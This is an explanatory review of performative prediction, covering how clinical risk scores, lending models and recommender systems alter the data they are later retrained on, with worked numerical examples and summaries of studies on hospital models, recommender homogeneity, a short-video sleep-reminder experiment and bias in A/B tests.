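A firm's performative power limits how much it can gain by steering its data. A firm with none can only learn from people's behaviour as it is. In a theoretical model that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, competition between two firms with interchangeable services is enough to reduce this power to zero.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt also sketch how a regulator might use such a measurement. Suppose 80% of a shopping site's visitors from search engines come through Google, and 70% of those arrive when the site is one of the top two results. If Google can divert 66% of clicks from the first result and a fifth less from the second, then even at the lower rate it controls at least 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or about 30%, of the site's search traffic. Only the 66% comes from their experiment, so this is an illustration, not an estimate for a real site.

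Powermeter measured how much rankings influence clicks, which is half of a feedback loop. The other half is how much those clicks change the next ranking, and only someone with access to Google's system could measure that.

### What randomizing costs the people concerned

Swapping two search results for a volunteer does little harm, but Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt still kept their changes small, partly because a test on Bing in the Commission's investigation had ended after a week, when users reacted to the poorer results. Randomizing predictions is harder to justify for loans, because a bank would in effect charge some people more at random. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang also note that the rules for lenders are currently an obstacle.

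By Wager and colleagues' formula, halving the noise requires four times as many people for the same precision. If the bank approves loans below a cut-off, the noise is then about half as likely to change the decision about each person, so it changes about twice as many decisions in total. But these decisions concern people closer to the cut-off, for whom the bank had less reason to decide one way or the other.

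Noise also adds error to the predictions. Wager and colleagues compare the squared error from leaving linear feedback uncorrected with the squared error from adding noise to correct it. The first is β² times the average squared prediction, and the second is at least σ_ν². If β is 0.2 and the average squared prediction is 1, the noise improves accuracy overall only if its standard deviation, σ_ν, is below 0.2. This comparison leaves out the harm that a feedback loop does to borrowers or patients, which can justify more noise than accuracy alone would.

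Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that it may be wrong to deploy a model at all if its influence is too subtle to detect with an acceptable number of interventions and no other method can detect it. This seems too strict when the influence is undetectable because it is weak. In the loan example, an ε of 0.02 would raise the stable coefficient only from 0.2 to 0.204. The argument is much stronger when cases are scarce, because with 50 people in each group and outcomes near 50%, a test would miss even a 20-point effect about half the time.

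Where the law allows it, a bank could randomly give some applicants a lower rate than their scores imply. Nobody would pay more because of the experiment, although some would pay less than others with the same history. The bank would give up some interest to learn how much its usual rates add to defaults, but it would learn nothing about the effect of raising them.

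## Clinical risk scores that change treatment

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. One model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. Rich Caruana and colleagues, who retold the story in 2015, explain that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate below that of other patients. The model's prediction was correct as long as asthma patients kept getting this care, but using it to send them home would have been dangerous.

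Suppose 5% of these patients die with intensive care and 25% die at home, and a hospital sends home anyone with a predicted risk below 10%. The first model predicts 5% for asthma patients, so they go home and 25% of them die. After retraining, the model predicts 25%, so the next asthma patients get intensive care. The model after that predicts 5% again. The predictions keep alternating, like those of the school that helped its students only when the model predicted they would fail.

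The misleading pattern in the original records came from doctors' decisions, so it was not auto-induced. The model would have started to change its own data only after deployment. The researchers caught the error because they could read the model's rules. A neural network was more accurate on the same records, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because nobody could tell what else it had learned.

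### When harm makes a model look more accurate

In the asthma case, the extra deaths would at least have contradicted the model's predictions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) analyses models whose harm confirms their predictions. In its main example, a hospital wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. It reserves the treatment for those likely to live longest, using a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment, even though fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

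Suppose there are 100 patients with each type of tumour. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive six months with radiotherapy and 20 without. The model learned from records in which everyone received radiotherapy, so it predicts 60% survival for slow-growing tumours and 40% for fast-growing ones.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing treated | Only fast-growing treated |
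|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow-growing | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Survivors, fast-growing | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination, or how well a model separates patients who have an outcome from those who don't. Here it is the chance that a random survivor has a higher score than a random patient who died, with ties counting half. For a model with only two scores, it is the average of the share of survivors with the high score and the share of deaths with the low score. When everyone is treated, both shares are 60%, so the AUC is 0.60. Under the hospital's new rule, they are 60/80 and 80/120, which average 0.71, so the model appears to have improved even though the rule leads to 20 more deaths.

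Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling, at a given treatment threshold, if its AUC is at least as high after deployment as before. They call it harmful if some group of patients has worse outcomes than under the old treatment policy. Their result covers two groups of patients, one treatment and one yes-or-no outcome. It assumes that doctors previously treated everyone or no one, that the model leads them to treat only one group, and that the mix of patients stays the same. If the group with the better predicted outcome gets the treatment, and the treatment never makes a good outcome less likely, the model is self-fulfilling. It is also harmful if it takes an effective treatment away from a group. Neither condition depends on the model's accuracy on the old records, so a successful validation at another hospital doesn't rule out harm.

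In the same example, a helpful model can look worse. If the hospital had previously treated no one and then gave radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours, 20 more would survive and the AUC would fall from 0.71 to 0.60. A hospital that withdrew models when their AUC fell would withdraw this one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest considering this possibility when reading studies such as a 2021 evaluation of a widely used sepsis model, since a low AUC can come from a poor model or from good treatment.

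Calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates, is a better check in this example. The model predicts that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive, but under the harmful rule only 20% do. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on the old records stays calibrated after deployment only if, for each group, either the treatment didn't change or the change had no effect on the outcome. They conclude that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions.

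This conclusion is too strong when a treatment has effects that the model doesn't predict. In the table's last column, the hospital withholds radiotherapy only from patients whose survival doesn't depend on it. The model stays calibrated, yet 100 patients avoid the side effects.

Calibration also no longer reveals the harm once the hospital retrains the model. The new model predicts 20% for fast-growing tumours, which matches the new records, and these patients still get no radiotherapy. The model is now performatively stable, and its records do not show that 20 more of these patients used to survive. Many evaluations would miss even the miscalibration that appeared before retraining, because most published validations of intensive care scores report only discrimination, as *Prognosis Prediction in Adult Intensive Care* notes.

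*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, *The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital where such a loop could continue for years. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. They don't get ECMO and they die, so the next model predicts 0%. Even if the machines improve enough to save such patients, the hospital won't find out, because it no longer has similar patients who received ECMO to compare with those who didn't.

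### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A high risk score can make its own prediction wrong by prompting treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that warns of hypotension, or dangerously low blood pressure, in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the blood pressure never drops, so the warning looks like a false alarm in the records.

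Suppose a hospital sees 200 patients a year with certain warning signs. Half of them develop hypotension without early treatment, but only 10% do with it. The model raises an alarm when the predicted risk is above 25%. In its first year of use it predicts 50%, doctors treat all 200 patients, and there are 20 cases instead of 100. If the hospital retrains on that year's records, the new model predicts 10% and raises no alarm, and the next year there are 100 cases again. If it retrains on all past years instead, the predicted risk hovers around the alarm threshold, as the school's predictions did, and the model raises no alarm in about three years out of eight.

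*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) reports the same pattern in a simulation with three stages. Bad outcomes became rarer when the system went into use and more common again after ordinary retraining. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) attributes the error to the old score's influence on treatment, which the new model does not account for.

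The direction of the loop thus depends on what doctors do with a score. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that a model that leads to very effective treatment may be the least accurate after deployment.

### Simulations of repeated updating

Hospitals have good reasons to update their models despite these risks. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that the first wave of COVID-19 changed the pattern of sepsis alerts so much that one hospital temporarily switched them off. Retraining on data from recent patients is the usual response to such external shifts.

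Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated the effects of retraining a model after doctors have acted on its predictions. Their data covered 130,000 patients at two hospital systems. In the main experiment, they divided intensive care records from Boston into ten periods, trained a model on one period to predict death, and "deployed" it in the next. They then relabelled some of the deaths it had correctly predicted as survivals, as if doctors had prevented them, and retrained the model.

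When doctors prevented 5% of the correctly predicted deaths, one round of retraining lowered the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. Specificity, the share of survivors whom the model correctly rated as low risk, fell from 0.44 to 0.27. Averaged over all rounds, specificity was 0.60 when doctors prevented none of these deaths, 0.48 when they prevented 5% and 0.41 when they prevented half. The retrained models tended to underestimate risk, as one would expect from the hypotension example.

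The damage is surprisingly large for so few prevented deaths, and a second assumption may explain part of it. Vaid and colleagues also assumed that 1% of patients correctly rated as low risk died of neglect because doctors trusted the rating. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 would otherwise die, at the simulation's initial accuracy and the lowest rate of 5%, successful warnings turn about 4.5 deaths into survivals, while neglect turns about four survivals into deaths. The result at that rate therefore can't be attributed to successful warnings alone.

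A model can also damage another model's data. Vaid and colleagues simulated a hospital that uses a model to prevent kidney injury and later trains another to predict death. Of 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury. The second model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.58 when the first model's warnings prevented 18 of these deaths, and to 0.54 when they prevented 185. In a third experiment, two models ran at once, and treatment based on one made the other's predictions out of date. According to ACP Internist, this reduced their effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

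Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated the self-fulfilling loop with 31,269 intensive care records. If the model wrongly predicted that a patient would die, doctors switched to palliative care, the patient died, and the next model was trained on a record that made the prediction look correct. The researchers set the first model to wrongly flag 20% of the patients who would survive. Over about 50 updates, this false positive rate kept rising on test data that the loop had not altered, while the AUC stayed flat. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't change if all scores rise together and more patients cross the threshold for palliative care.

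In another run, a model trained on records up to 1997 and never updated did much worse than one updated every year when predictions did not affect outcomes. When predictions did affect outcomes, the model that was never updated did better. Neither choice is attractive for a hospital whose patients are also changing for reasons unrelated to the model.

Their follow-up, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), looked for ways to slow the damage. A stricter threshold, with a false positive rate of 9% instead of 19%, gave better long-run results. Simple models deteriorated less than deep networks, which had more capacity to fit the false labels. Frequent updates did more harm when the hospital discarded old records than when it kept them. These experiments assumed the worst case, in which every patient wrongly flagged as dying dies.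 In the 2020 study, doctors who were sceptical of the predictions weakened the loop considerably.

The most effective correction in the 2022 study was to leave out every new patient the model had flagged. Vaid and colleagues tried a similar correction, along with an extra input that recorded whether doctors had acted on the prediction, but these mostly failed to restore specificity. Leaving out flagged patients removes misleading outcomes but also most of the new information about high-risk patients.

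### Evidence from a deployed hospital model

Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, came closer to measuring this loop in a working hospital. They studied CHARTwatch, which since October 2020 has warned staff at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto when patients on medical wards may be about to deteriorate. For 100 consecutive alerts, they surveyed clinicians and reviewed patients' charts. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of the alerts and were more likely to act when they agreed.

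The observed results best matched a simulation in which alerts prevented about 10% of the bad outcomes that the model correctly predicted. At that rate, each retraining lowered the AUC by less than 2%, although the losses added up over time. Vaid and colleagues found a much larger drop, nearly 10%, at half that rate of prevention. The Toronto study gives a more realistic estimate of the rate, but it still relies on people's judgement of what would have happened without an alert, and the retraining was simulated.

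Direct evidence of a hospital model getting worse through its own success is still scarce. The intensive care examples in the *Lancet Digital Health* article illustrate the problem but don't measure it. Boeken and colleagues cite a review that found hardly any post-deployment evaluations of the medical AI devices US regulators approved from 2015 to 2020. Hospitals also often don't keep the records needed to detect this kind of decline. *When Prediction Shapes the Future* (Xie, Zhang and Cheung, 2026) proposes storing each prediction with the model version, the rule for acting on the prediction, the action, any human override and the outcome. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid also recommends that health systems track which patients a model's predictions have affected.

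### Predicting risk under a stated treatment

With such records, a model can predict a patient's risk of hypotension both with and without early treatment, rather than just whether the patient will develop it. Balcarcel and colleagues call this prediction under intervention. In the sepsis example the two risks are 10% and 50%, and they remain correct however many patients doctors treat. Doctors can also compare them to see who would benefit most, which they can't do with a single risk score. In the radiotherapy example, the model would predict no gain for slow-growing tumours and a gain of 20 points for fast-growing ones.

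This approach requires much more from the data. The hospital needs overlap and must know every reason for treatment that also affects the outcome. Suppose that doctors treat 160 of the 200 patients with warning signs and leave 40 untreated because they look well. If 12 of those 40 develop hypotension, the estimated untreated risk is 30%, although the true untreated risk for all 200 is 50%. The same problem affects monitoring a model only on untreated patients, a simple approach that Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024) discuss in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*. In the pneumonia records, the problem would have been a lack of overlap, because very few asthma patients had gone without intensive care.

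A less ambitious goal is to estimate the risk a patient would face if the hospital didn't use the score, which Boeken and colleagues call the baseline predictor. They prove that the hospital can't estimate this risk from records made after deployment without randomization or further information. A record of treatments may be enough if the score affects patients only through treatment. The hospital uses recent records to estimate the risk with and without treatment, and older records to find how often doctors treated such patients before the score existed. If they treated a quarter of them early, and the risk is 10% with early treatment and 50% without it, the baseline risk is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 50%, or 40%.

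### Withholding the score from some doctors

A hospital can measure the baseline risk directly by withholding the scores of some randomly chosen patients. It then trains each new model on these patients, whose outcomes the old model didn't influence. If doctors treat only after an alarm, withholding the scores of 20 of the 200 sepsis patients each year leads to about ten cases of hypotension among them instead of two. The hospital can then estimate the 50% baseline risk with a standard error of 11 percentage points. A larger group would give a better estimate but leave more patients without a warning. Adam and colleagues also doubt that clinicians would trust a system that randomly treats similar patients differently.

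This method would not have corrected the pneumonia model. Patients without a score still receive the usual care, which for asthma patients was intensive care. All the original pneumonia patients were in effect a group without a score, and the model still learned that asthma was a sign of low risk.

A trial tests whether using the score helps patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomized trial, which randomly selects the caregivers, wards or hospitals that have access to the model. In the radiotherapy example, overall survival would be 50% without the model and 40% with it, so a large enough trial would detect the harm, which the AUC does not show. Randomizing whole wards rather than individual patients also avoids the risk that doctors apply what they learn from some patients' scores to patients whose scores are withheld.

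Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such trials are expensive, sometimes unethical and can take years, by which time the patients or the model may have changed. A trial also tests only one version of the model and one rule for using it, and the next retraining may change both. But the wards without the model provide the kind of records a hospital needs for that retraining, so some of the money spent on a trial also goes toward improving the model.

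## Recommender systems trained on responses to their own recommendations

Viewers can't respond to a film that a video site never shows them. The site records plays, and a play normally requires both that the site showed the film and that the viewer chose it. If a recommender uses plays as a direct measure of taste, its estimates of what viewers like will also reflect what the site showed them.

Suppose a site offers two films, and viewers play each one 20% of the times it is shown to them. If the site shows film A 800 times and film B 200 times, it records 160 plays of A and 40 of B. A model that ranks films by plays will rate A four times as highly as B and keep putting it first. Dividing each film's plays by the number of times it was shown corrects this error, which also occurs with crimes in the police urn model.

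Division can't help with films that a viewer has never been offered. Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, imagine two viewers, one who likes drama and horror and one who likes drama and science fiction. The site happens to recommend a drama to both first, and both rate it highly. It keeps recommending dramas, the ratings stay high, and the model ends up predicting the same taste for both viewers. Every rating is correct, but none shows how either viewer responds to other genres. Recommending one science fiction film to both would have revealed the difference.

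*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) uses the term algorithmic confounding for what happens when a platform models its users' behaviour without accounting for its own recommendations. Taste is the confounder, because it shaped the past choices from which the recommendations come and also shapes the next choice. Horror fans who are shown horror recommendations will watch many of the recommended films, but they would have found some of those films anyway. The logs therefore make recommendations look more effective than they are, and also give a distorted picture of what people like.

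### A simulation of repeated retraining

Chaney and colleagues wanted to know whether the loop makes people behave more alike than their tastes warrant. They simulated 100 users on a platform that adds ten new items in every time step. Each user gets a fixed amount of enjoyment from each item. Users can foresee most of it, about 98% on average, but they also favour items near the top of the list. At each step a user picks the item with the highest value of

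n^(−0.8) · P

where n is the item's rank and P is the enjoyment the user expects from it. An item in tenth place therefore beats the item in first place only if the user expects to enjoy it more than 6.3 times as much. Nobody picks the same item twice.

The researchers compared four common kinds of recommender. One ranks items by overall popularity, one matches items' attributes to users' profiles (content filtering), one uses the choices of a user's friends (social filtering), and one represents each user and item as a short list of numbers learned from past choices (matrix factorization). They also included a recommender that orders items at random and an ideal one with access to every user's true tastes.

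To measure homogeneity, the researchers paired each user with the user whom the recommender considered most similar. They computed the pair's Jaccard index, which is the number of items both users have chosen divided by the number that at least one has chosen. If two users have chosen 50 items each and 20 of these are the same, the index is 20/80, or 0.25. People with similar tastes should choose some of the same items, so the researchers subtracted the same pair's index under the ideal recommender.

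When the recommenders trained only once, halfway through, pairs became slightly too similar and then returned to the ideal level. When they retrained at every step after the first ten, all except the random one made pairs too similar, and the excess kept growing. Users paired at random also became too similar, most under the popularity ranking and least under content filtering. Chaney and colleagues found no corresponding gain in utility, the enjoyment users got from their choices. The users whose utility fell furthest below what the ideal recommender would have given them were generally those who had become most like their neighbours.

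This last pattern doesn't show that homogeneity caused the loss, because a model that describes someone's unusual tastes badly will give that person poor recommendations that also tend to suit other people. Tastes are fixed in the simulation, so all of the effect comes from what people choose and none from concept shift. The results therefore can't show whether a recommender might gain by making its users' tastes more predictable.

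### Whether feedback causes the homogeneity

A real recommender differs from an ideal one in ways other than its feedback loop. Matrix factorization, for example, reduces each person's taste to a few numbers estimated from limited data, which could make recommendations too similar even without the loop. To isolate the loop's effect, Krauth and colleagues compared two copies of the same recommender, one trained on responses to its own recommendations and the other on responses to randomly chosen items.

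Krauth and colleagues ran this comparison with matrix factorization in two simulated worlds. In the first, built from real film ratings, the copy inside the feedback loop gave users more similar recommendations than the copy that learned from random items, as expected. In the second, a new implementation of Chaney and colleagues' simulation, the copy inside the loop gave users less similar recommendations, so feedback had reduced homogeneity. Krauth and colleagues suggest that a model's built-in assumptions and the number of data points sometimes matter more than feedback.

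The two studies aren't strictly comparable. The later one tested only one type of recommender and measured the overlap in what it recommended, whereas Chaney and colleagues measured the overlap in what people chose. Their finding that retrained recommenders made users more alike than the ideal one did could still be correct, but the later result weakens the case that feedback was the cause. In the earlier study, the recommenders that trained only once learned from data free of their own recommendations, but none of the four was repeatedly retrained on such data. The study therefore couldn't separate the effect of feedback from that of repeated retraining.

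The effect on accuracy was more consistent. In both worlds, the recommender inside the loop predicted users' ratings less accurately without a correction than with one, and learning from random items usually gave the best predictions. The correction is a form of inverse propensity weighting, based on the probability that the site would recommend an item to a user given what the model had inferred at the time. Many sites never recommend an item twice to the same person, so this probability falls to zero after the first recommendation. Krauth and colleagues then use the person's earlier response, assuming it would still be the same, which fails if recommendations change people's tastes.

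In a further test with 3,000 simulated users, the correction reduced the squared error of predicted ratings by 9%, compared with 5% for the best earlier method. The conditions were favourable because every item a user hadn't yet seen had some chance of being shown, and the user's 100 highest-ranked items were each only ten times as likely to appear as any other. On a site that always shows the top of its list, lower-ranked items have no chance of appearing.

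### Variety for each person and for everyone together

Recommenders might also give each person more variety while concentrating total demand on fewer items, a combination researchers call the diversity paradox. Suppose ten readers each buy books only by their own favourite author. If a bookshop persuades all ten to alternate between that favourite and the same bestselling author, each reader reads two authors instead of one, but the bestselling author gets half of all sales.

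Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in a simulation based on Amazon purchases, described in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*. Four months later, most of the same researchers revised their interpretation, arguing in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) that the gain in individual variety is an illusion that disappears when one follows the loop over time.

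The 2026 study used purchase records from Amazon and listening records from the music service Last.fm to simulate two years of choices under each of eight recommenders, which retrained every month. For each choice, a simulated user followed the recommender with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, which the researchers set at values from 0 to 1. Otherwise the user chose from a mixture of popular items, personal favourites and unfamiliar items. The researchers measured variety with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if a person consumes all of their items equally often and approaches 1 if one item accounts for nearly all of their consumption.

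After two years, users with higher adoption rates generally had more even consumption, clearly on Last.fm but only slightly on Amazon. Total demand on Amazon became more concentrated. Under the most extreme recommender, its Gini coefficient was 0.71 with no adoption and 0.95 with full adoption. Three of the eight recommenders more than doubled the similarity between Amazon users, but on Last.fm similarity rose by at most about 15%.

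The argument that the individual gain is illusory is based on the fact that each person's consumption became less even over the months at every adoption rate. But this also happened at an adoption rate of zero, where nobody follows the recommender, so recommendations can't fully explain the decline. The simulated users' habit of returning to favourites is a likely cause. The Gini coefficient can also rise simply because a history gets longer, since someone's first ten purchases may all be different and repeats come later.

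Measuring the effect of recommendations requires comparing people who follow them with otherwise identical people who don't, at the same point in time. The 2026 study also made this comparison, and the result supports the older conclusion that recommendations increase individual variety in this sense. "Variety" may still overstate the effect, because a person who listens to two artists equally often has a Gini coefficient of 0, a better score than someone who listens to fifty artists unevenly would get. Barlacchi and colleagues note that one recommender made listening on Last.fm more even by redistributing attention among artists whom people already knew.

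### The sleep-reminder experiment

These simulations all depend on an assumed rule for how people choose. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a randomized experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms, where a typical user's feed contains about 400 videos a day. The platform wanted to discourage late-night use, so 28 celebrities recorded short clips telling viewers in a friendly way that it was late and time to go to sleep.

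The campaign ran from April 29 to May 6, 2022, and the platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to the treatment group. Its recommender normally gives every video a score for each user and serves the videos with the highest scores. For treated users who opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform added a fixed bonus to the scores of the reminder clips. The bonus ended once a user had received one clip.

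Luo and colleagues followed 100,000 users from each group. About 18.5% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. During the campaign, the treatment group's late-night use was 14.75% higher than the control group's, and its total use was 2.18% higher. If the whole effect came from the additional 16% of users who received a reminder because of the bonus, their late-night use rose by about 93%.

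The difference shrank after the campaign but lasted for at least eight weeks. The weekly estimates in the table differ slightly from the daily estimates for the campaign.

| Week | Effect on late-night use | Effect on total use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign | +13.8% | +2.1% |
| 1 week later | +6.9% | +0.9% |
| 4 weeks later | +5.0% | +0.9% |
| 8 weeks later | +3.6% | not significant |

The lasting effect on late-night use is statistically well established. The effect on total use after the campaign is less certain, because the estimates are only about twice their standard errors. As expected, there was no difference among people who never opened the app at night during the campaign. Among those who hadn't used it at night in the week before, late-night use was about 2% lower in the treatment group, as the platform had hoped, but the evidence for this is weak.

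### What the campaign may have taught the recommender

Luo and colleagues explain the result as forced exploration. In their account, the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities and rarely showed them celebrity videos, so it got little evidence that it was wrong. The reminders produced that evidence, and the recommender updated its estimates and kept showing these users more of what they liked after the campaign ended.

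Their model adds a threshold, because changing a recommendation policy has costs. Let m be the recommender's estimate of the ideal share of celebrity content for a group of users, and θ the true ideal share. After new data arrive, the estimate becomes on average

(1 − ω)m + ωθ

where ω, between 0 and 1, is larger when the data are more informative. The platform changes its policy only if the estimate has moved by more than a certain amount.

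Suppose the recommender's estimate is 10%, the true ideal is 30%, and the platform changes the feed only when the estimate moves by more than five points. If ordinary data have a weight of 0.1, the estimate rises to 12% and the feed stays the same. If the campaign's data have a weight of 0.5, the estimate rises to 20% and the feed changes. The new policy remains in place without the bonus because it suits the users better.

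However, the model allows only one period of ordinary data. If the recommender accumulated evidence over four such periods, its estimate would move by about six points, and it would correct itself without a campaign. The explanation therefore works best if ordinary recommendations provide almost no information about celebrity content. But by the platform's own figures, the average control user's feed already included about eight celebrity videos a day, and the fifth of users with the least exposure got about three. It isn't obvious why the recommender should have learned so much from one more clip.

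### Evidence that the algorithm changed

The researchers couldn't observe the recommender's estimates of people's tastes, so they looked for changes in its output. Treated users' feeds changed and stayed different for the eight weeks after the campaign. The share of gaming videos rose by 3.9%, from 3.92% of the feed to about 4.07%, while the share of videos about books fell by 2.4%. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the experiment tended to gain the most. Celebrity content itself gained 1.5% during the campaign but only 0.6% afterwards, less than games, anime or astrology. That smaller gain is a little hard to explain by a hidden taste for celebrities.

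Users played a larger share of the videos they were served in nearly every category, with no clear link to celebrity content, so the reminders probably didn't work simply as advertisements for celebrities. Luo and colleagues conclude that the recommender had become better at picking videos within each category. The same pattern would appear if users had become more willing to watch whatever came next. However, the researchers point out that viewing of live streams, which the short-video recommender doesn't control, didn't change, and this counts against a general increase in enthusiasm for the app.

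They also expected the largest changes among people with a moderate amount of celebrity content in their earlier feeds, since the recommender would have been least sure about them. The share of celebrity content rose by 1.1% and 1.7% in the two groups where they expected the largest changes, by 0.6% in the two groups with the least earlier exposure, and not at all in the group with the most earlier exposure. But the differences between groups were at most about 1.5 times their standard errors, so they could easily be due to chance.

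The biggest gap in the evidence concerns the time of day, which the recommender uses to score videos. If the campaign got people into the habit of staying up later, a larger share of their daily feed would be videos the platform recommends at night, so the mix of categories would change even if the algorithm stayed the same. Luo and colleagues argue that habit would only repeat people's earlier viewing patterns, but a new habit of watching at 2 a.m. would change them. Comparing the two groups' feeds at the same hour would help separate the effect of later viewing from a change in the algorithm.

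Randomization shows that the campaign increased use, but not whether it did so by changing the algorithm or the users. To find out, the platform could randomly select half of the treated users and leave their responses to the campaign out of the recommender's training data. If the recommender's learning explains the lasting effect, most of that effect should be absent in this half.

If Luo and colleagues are right, the campaign produced new data that corrected an error in the recommender's model of its users, as random picks can for an ε-greedy learner. On their account, late-night use went up because the recommender used the corrected model to keep people watching.

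### Comparing two recommenders that share data

The platform's recommender trains on data from all its users, so anything it learned from the treatment group could also have changed the control group's feeds. Luo and colleagues therefore regard their estimates as lower bounds. The bias is probably small in their experiment, where only 10% of users were treated, but it can be large in a test that compares two recommenders.

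Companies rely on A/B tests to choose between recommenders because old logs are a poor basis for the choice. Chaney and colleagues warn that logs gathered under one recommender favour others that resemble it. In an A/B test, the company instead assigns each user at random to one of two recommenders and compares the results. Both recommenders usually keep learning during the test, and both learn from all users' data, so each one's performance depends partly on data that the other produced. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls the resulting error symbiosis bias.

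They describe the problem in terms of potential outcomes, the results that a user would have under different conditions. Let Y(z, d) be a user's viewing time with recommender z after it has learned from data d. The company wants to know the average of

Y(1, d₁) − Y(0, d₀)

where d₁ is the data that would exist if everyone used recommender 1, and d₀ the data if everyone used recommender 0. In the test, both recommenders learn from a mixture, so the company sees Y(1, d_mix) for some users and Y(0, d_mix) for the others. An ordinary experiment reveals one of the two outcomes of interest for each user. This one reveals neither.

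To calculate the bias, Brennan and colleagues use a simpler model, in which user i's outcome is

β_z + δ_z M + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ γ_zz′

Here β_z is the basic performance of the user's recommender z, M is the number of items it can recommend, and δ_z is the benefit of each item. The weight wᵢⱼ measures how much user j's behaviour reveals about user i. The last term, γ_zz′, is the benefit that recommender z gets from data about a user of recommender z′.

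Suppose recommender 1 shows many new videos and recommender 0 shows mostly proven ones. New videos are often disappointing, so without learning from other users, recommender 1 would achieve 48 minutes of viewing a day and recommender 0 would achieve 50. But responses to new videos are informative. Either recommender would gain 6 minutes if all the data came from users of recommender 1, but only 1 minute if it all came from users of recommender 0.

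If the company gave everyone recommender 1, viewing time would be 48 + 6, or 54 minutes. With recommender 0 it would be 50 + 1, or 51 minutes, which is 3 minutes less. In an A/B test with equal groups, each recommender gets half of its data from each group, so both gain 3.5 minutes. Recommender 0 then benefits from recommender 1's exploration without losing viewing time to exploration itself. The results are 51.5 minutes for recommender 1 and 53.5 for recommender 0, so the test makes the better recommender look 2 minutes worse.

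With equal groups and the weights wᵢⱼ adding up to 1 for each user, the bias is

½(γ₀₀ − γ₁₁ + γ₁₀ − γ₀₁)

which here is ½(1 − 6 + 1 − 6), or −5 minutes.

### Evidence from an experiment across countries

Brennan and colleagues looked for this leak in an experiment on a large industrial recommender system. The company assigned the treatment, a recommender that boosted recently published content, to whole countries rather than to individual users. These countries made up 25% of the experiment. People mostly watch what others in their own country watch, but some content is popular in several countries.

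If data from treated countries improve recommendations elsewhere, the effect should be strongest in control countries whose users have similar interests. The researchers did find that the more a control country's viewing had overlapped with that of treated countries before the experiment, the more its users engaged with recent content during it. In treated countries, overlap with other treated countries made almost no difference. The leak therefore seems to run mainly from the recommender that explores to the one that doesn't, as in the example.

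Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence isn't fully rigorous. The company randomized which countries got the new recommender but not which countries have similar tastes. Viewers in treated countries may also have told people in similar countries about new videos, which would produce the same pattern without any leak through the training data.

### Ways to keep the data apart

A good test has to keep a recommender's effect on its own future data, which is part of what the company wants to measure, and remove its effect on its competitor's data, which causes the bias. Brennan and colleagues compare three designs that try to separate the two effects. The table applies these designs to the example.

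| Design | Recommender 1 | Recommender 0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each used by everyone (the truth) | 54 | 51 | +3 |
| Ordinary A/B test | 51.5 | 53.5 | −2 |
| Cluster randomization | 53.5 | 51.5 | +2 |
| Data diversion | 51 | 50.5 | +0.5 |
| User-corpus co-diversion | 48 | 48.5 | −0.5 |

Cluster randomization assigns groups of similar users, such as whole countries, to the same recommender. If 80% of what a recommender learns about a user comes from the user's own cluster, as assumed in the table, only the other 20% is subject to the leak, and the bias falls from −5 minutes to −1. The main drawback is a larger standard error, which grows roughly by a factor of √(N/C) when N users form C clusters. Grouping a million users into 100 clusters would therefore make it about 100 times as large. The increase is smaller if users within a cluster differ a great deal, because their differences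 partly average out, but the loss of precision can still be severe.

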